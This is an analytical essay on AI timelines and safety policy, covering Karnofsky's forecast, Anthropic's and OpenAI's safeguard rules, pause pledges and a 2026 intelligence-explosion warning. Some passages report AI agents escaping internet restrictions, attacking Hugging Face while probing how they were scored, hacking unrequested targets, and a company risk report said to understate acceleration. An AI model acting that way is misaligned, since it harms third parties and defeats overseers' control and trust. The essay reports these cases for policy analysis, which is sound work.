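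This is a good answer to the charge that Karnofsky picked 10% only to avoid sounding overconfident, but the figure still came down to the judgement of about half a dozen people. He also argued that nobody had a solid justification for going below 10%, which isn't a reason to go above it. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* later used 2036 as a target year so that readers could compare its result with Karnofsky's. Its estimate of 8% is close, but Davidson was working for the same funder.

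At first, the priority took more senior staff time than money, because few projects were ready to fund. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky preferred work that would help in many scenarios, especially getting more people with technical skills to think about the risks. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, and he worried that publicity about the risks would lead to exaggerated news stories and bad laws.

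He also worried about working in an echo chamber, so his team asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle for their views. The 25 who agreed to talk included fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but some well-known researchers who might have been sceptical declined.

The echo chamber is a bigger problem today. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company after that. Many of the short timelines of November 2026 rely on Anthropic's data, so they are not fully independent support for a forecast that began with two of its founders. Nobody can score that forecast yet, because its 20-year period ends in 2036.

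### A panel that saw no imminent threat

Four months after Karnofsky's posts, a panel of academics and industry researchers published a much calmer assessment, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). It was the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is planned as a century-long series of periodic assessments (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). The report considered how AI might change transport, healthcare, policing and other parts of city life. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" (quoted in a 2016 blog summary with the same title) and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with lasting goals of their own.

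Karnofsky could have agreed with much of this. He gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. If that 10% is spread evenly over those years, it gives about 7% by 2030, and few people would call something with a 7% chance of happening in 14 years imminent. The panel was asking what would probably happen, while he was asking what was likely enough to prepare for.

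Their recommendations also overlapped. The panel wanted governments to acquire technical expertise in AI and fund more research on its security and effects on society. Both would be useful whether or not transformative AI came early.

The panel's remark about machines with lasting goals now needs a qualification. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) mentions the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. METR concluded that the agents that then attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored their test. This behaviour was much more independent than anything the panel described, although the agents' aim was not a lasting goal.

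### Safeguards without proof

For the most worrying abilities, some AI companies require precautions until they have evidence that a model is safe enough, whereas safety rules often require no action until there is evidence of danger. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a danger threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

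Anthropic first used this rule to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the previous model was far enough below this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out" that the stricter safeguards were necessary. It did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, so a model can pass this kind of test.

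The main safeguard was a set of other AI models that monitored conversations and blocked dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people to report ways round these filters, and made the model harder to steal by limiting how fast data could leave its systems and requiring two people to authorise certain actions. Anthropic had started preparing before it knew whether Opus 4 would need these protections, partly because it expected the first version of them to have faults.

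If the model turns out to lack the dangerous ability, Anthropic will have added unnecessary safeguards and annoyed some of its users. The company accepted that its filters would sometimes block legitimate requests and would use extra computing power, an amount it called moderate without giving a figure. Scientists who needed the blocked information had to go through a vetting process. These burdens are mostly reversible, because the company reserved the right to return to weaker safeguards.

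Suppose a company applies the rule to ten models and two of them have the dangerous ability. It pays for unnecessary safeguards on the other eight. If it waited for proof, it would save that money but leave the two dangerous models unprotected in the meantime. The rule is worthwhile if the harm from leaving one dangerous model unprotected is more than four times the cost of safeguards for one model.

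Proof may also take a long time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. This is evidence against a large effect, but so few people in either group succeeded that even this expensive trial could not rule out a moderate one.

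The rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't specify how small the chance of danger must be before a company can say it has ruled the danger out, so the company decides. Also, once models score near the top of the available tests, companies can no longer use those tests to show that a model lacks an ability, and if every new model triggers the rule, triggering it is no longer informative.

### GPT-6 Astra

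OpenAI applied similar reasoning to GPT-6 Astra, with more disruption to its own work. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, and a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach this level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

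OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes further delays. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. The July attack on Hugging Face was also a reason for caution, so we can't attribute all of the delay to the rule. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, with the full abilities available only to a small group of testers.

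This time OpenAI concluded that the ability was real, and the rule had given the company 25 days to prepare before it was sure. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute support that conclusion. The Next Web reported in September that the institute ran Astra in a simulation without OpenAI's hacking filters. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

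Anthropic seems to have been less cautious about the pace of its own research than about weapons. METR thinks that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster research, and ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". If Anthropic had treated this threshold as it treated the one for weapons, a plausible crossing would have been enough reason to act.

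### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A filter is much less of a burden on a company than a pause. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so it would have had to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and weakened this commitment. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping training models while rivals continued wouldn't help anyone.

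This argument has some merit. A pause by one company out of several averts only a small share of the expected loss, because the others can still cause most of the harm. If the most careful company pauses, less careful ones could take the lead and make things worse. But the new condition greatly weakens the pledge, because a company is unlikely to have a significant lead in a close race, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners. And each company that reserves the right to continue gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

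Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in August and September 2026. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks, after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 20 September, OpenAI found that an agent in training had got round its internet restrictions. It then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools. So far, companies have added filters when they could not rule out a danger, but have usually waited for an incident before stopping work.

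### The warning of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion, published on 28 September, has more than 20 authors. They include Hinton, Pachocki, Clark, Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who founded the Stanford study in 2014. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

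*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports a warning from researchers who do not claim that such an explosion is certain. They acknowledge that too little computing power, difficulty automating research, diminishing returns and slow training runs are obstacles. Some of their extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. If AI reached the level of human experts, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's progress then takes a few weeks.

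They expect large benefits, such as medical cures that arrive years earlier. They also fear that AI could change faster than society can adapt, escape human control, or weaken the checks on powerful people.

They propose mandatory incident reports and independent evaluators so that governments can better see how far AI companies have automated their own research. They also want safety requirements for testing powerful systems, ways to slow or pause some AI work if necessary, and more preparation for the consequences. They want this done in advance because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

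Most of these proposals need so few resources that they are worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, though officials could abuse a power to pause AI work. The paper was written partly by people with inside knowledge of the companies, but some of the evidence is a company's report about itself. For example, Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only light supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

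### Should the industry slow down?

Two weeks before the paper appeared, Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, had urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and working with other countries. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed to do the same.

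Getting AI companies to slow down is harder than getting them to promise access to evaluators. METR was at Anthropic when Amodei published his essay calling for restraint, and it found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since he wanted companies to slow down together, but it shows that a call for restraint changes little by itself.

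President Trump rejects a slowdown. In September he promised never to "stifle" AI and said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News. His main reason is competition, and his December 2025 executive order argued that American companies must be free from cumbersome regulation to win the global AI race.

If America slowed down alone and China continued at full speed, America could lose its lead without reducing the danger much. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that both countries can check. On 25 September the American government announced regular talks with China on advanced AI and a shared channel for reporting AI incidents. The talks may achieve nothing, but a government that wanted to know whether a joint slowdown was possible would start with something like them.

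Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has other reasons. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that companies should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. In a podcast in January 2026 he complained that constant talk of doom scares people away from investing in work that would make AI safer and more useful. (He said both before Amodei called for a slowdown.)

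Huang is right that better AI can improve safety. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4, for example, are language models, and the company planned to improve them by using more capable models. But this helps only if safeguards improve at least as fast as the dangers grow, and the incidents of 2026 happened at companies that spend heavily on both safety and capability. Huang also has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, which would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

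Mark Zuckerberg of Meta takes a middle position. He suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Delaying models case by case avoids holding back harmless systems, but it depends on each company noticing the danger in time and being willing to fall behind its rivals.

### Since October

The American government still relies mainly on voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Nvidia, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". In early November ETV Bharat described the administration as encouraging companies to regulate themselves.

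Some American states have gone further. California has required developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November, and its other requirements take effect in January 2027. Part of what the September paper recommends is therefore already in state law, though not in national law.

Anthropic's most important step was to let METR examine its unreleased models and publish the results. McCandlish has promised a company analysis explaining where Anthropic stands under its safety policy, and he expects to announce new safety and security measures with it. He also said METR's review was separate from Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what ETV Bharat reports could be the largest such sale ever. Shareholders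 may make a costly pause harder to justify, although a listed company also has to tell investors about its risks.

### What makes sense at any speed

In an April 2026 review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful on almost any timeline from those that make sense only if AI develops at a particular speed. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it, so its principles are worth judging more by the reasons given for them than by the authority of RAND, the research organisation behind it. The table applies this distinction to the measures in this section and a few others from the review.

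| Measure | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI | Improve ordinary regulation | Can spot dangers before release, if they have access to unreleased models |
| Regular reports on how much AI research AI does | Cost little | Give early warning of an intelligence explosion |
| Spare capacity in unemployment insurance and retraining | Helps in any recession | Helps, but may be too small |
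| A power to pause training, prepared but unused | Costs little, with some risk of abuse | Allows a quick response |
| Strict safety rules for all advanced models now | Burden small companies and delay useful products | Prevent accidents, if the rules are well designed |
| An immediate slowdown | Delays benefits | Buys time, if rivals slow down too |

Testing, reporting and spare capacity in public services are worthwhile on almost any timeline. Strict rules for every advanced model and an immediate slowdown make sense mainly if progress is fast, so anyone who proposes them should say how likely they think that is. A prepared power to pause falls between these two groups. It takes little effort to set up, but is worthwhile only if the government has good safeguards against abusing it.

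Sarma and colleagues also recommend different triggers for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for workers can wait until jobs and wages change, provided the government has already built the system to deliver it. Research funding and training should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting them is expensive.

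They would rather use such signs to prompt a reassessment than as automatic triggers, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. One of their signs is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure rose by 25 percentage points in five months. At a steady 5 points a month, it would pass 50% in January 2027, or by about October 2026 if the odds kept growing at the same rate instead. The measures differ, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but a government that waits for an annual review could easily miss when the threshold is passed.

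Even measures that suit every timeline can fail if they take too long. A government needs years to build a team of experts or reform unemployment insurance, and Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest credible timelines much of what they recommend would not be ready. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that we can't always leave these problems to future AI systems, as some people hope to do. A future system might draft an excellent law on pausing AI research in an afternoon, for example, but a legislature would still have to debate and pass it.
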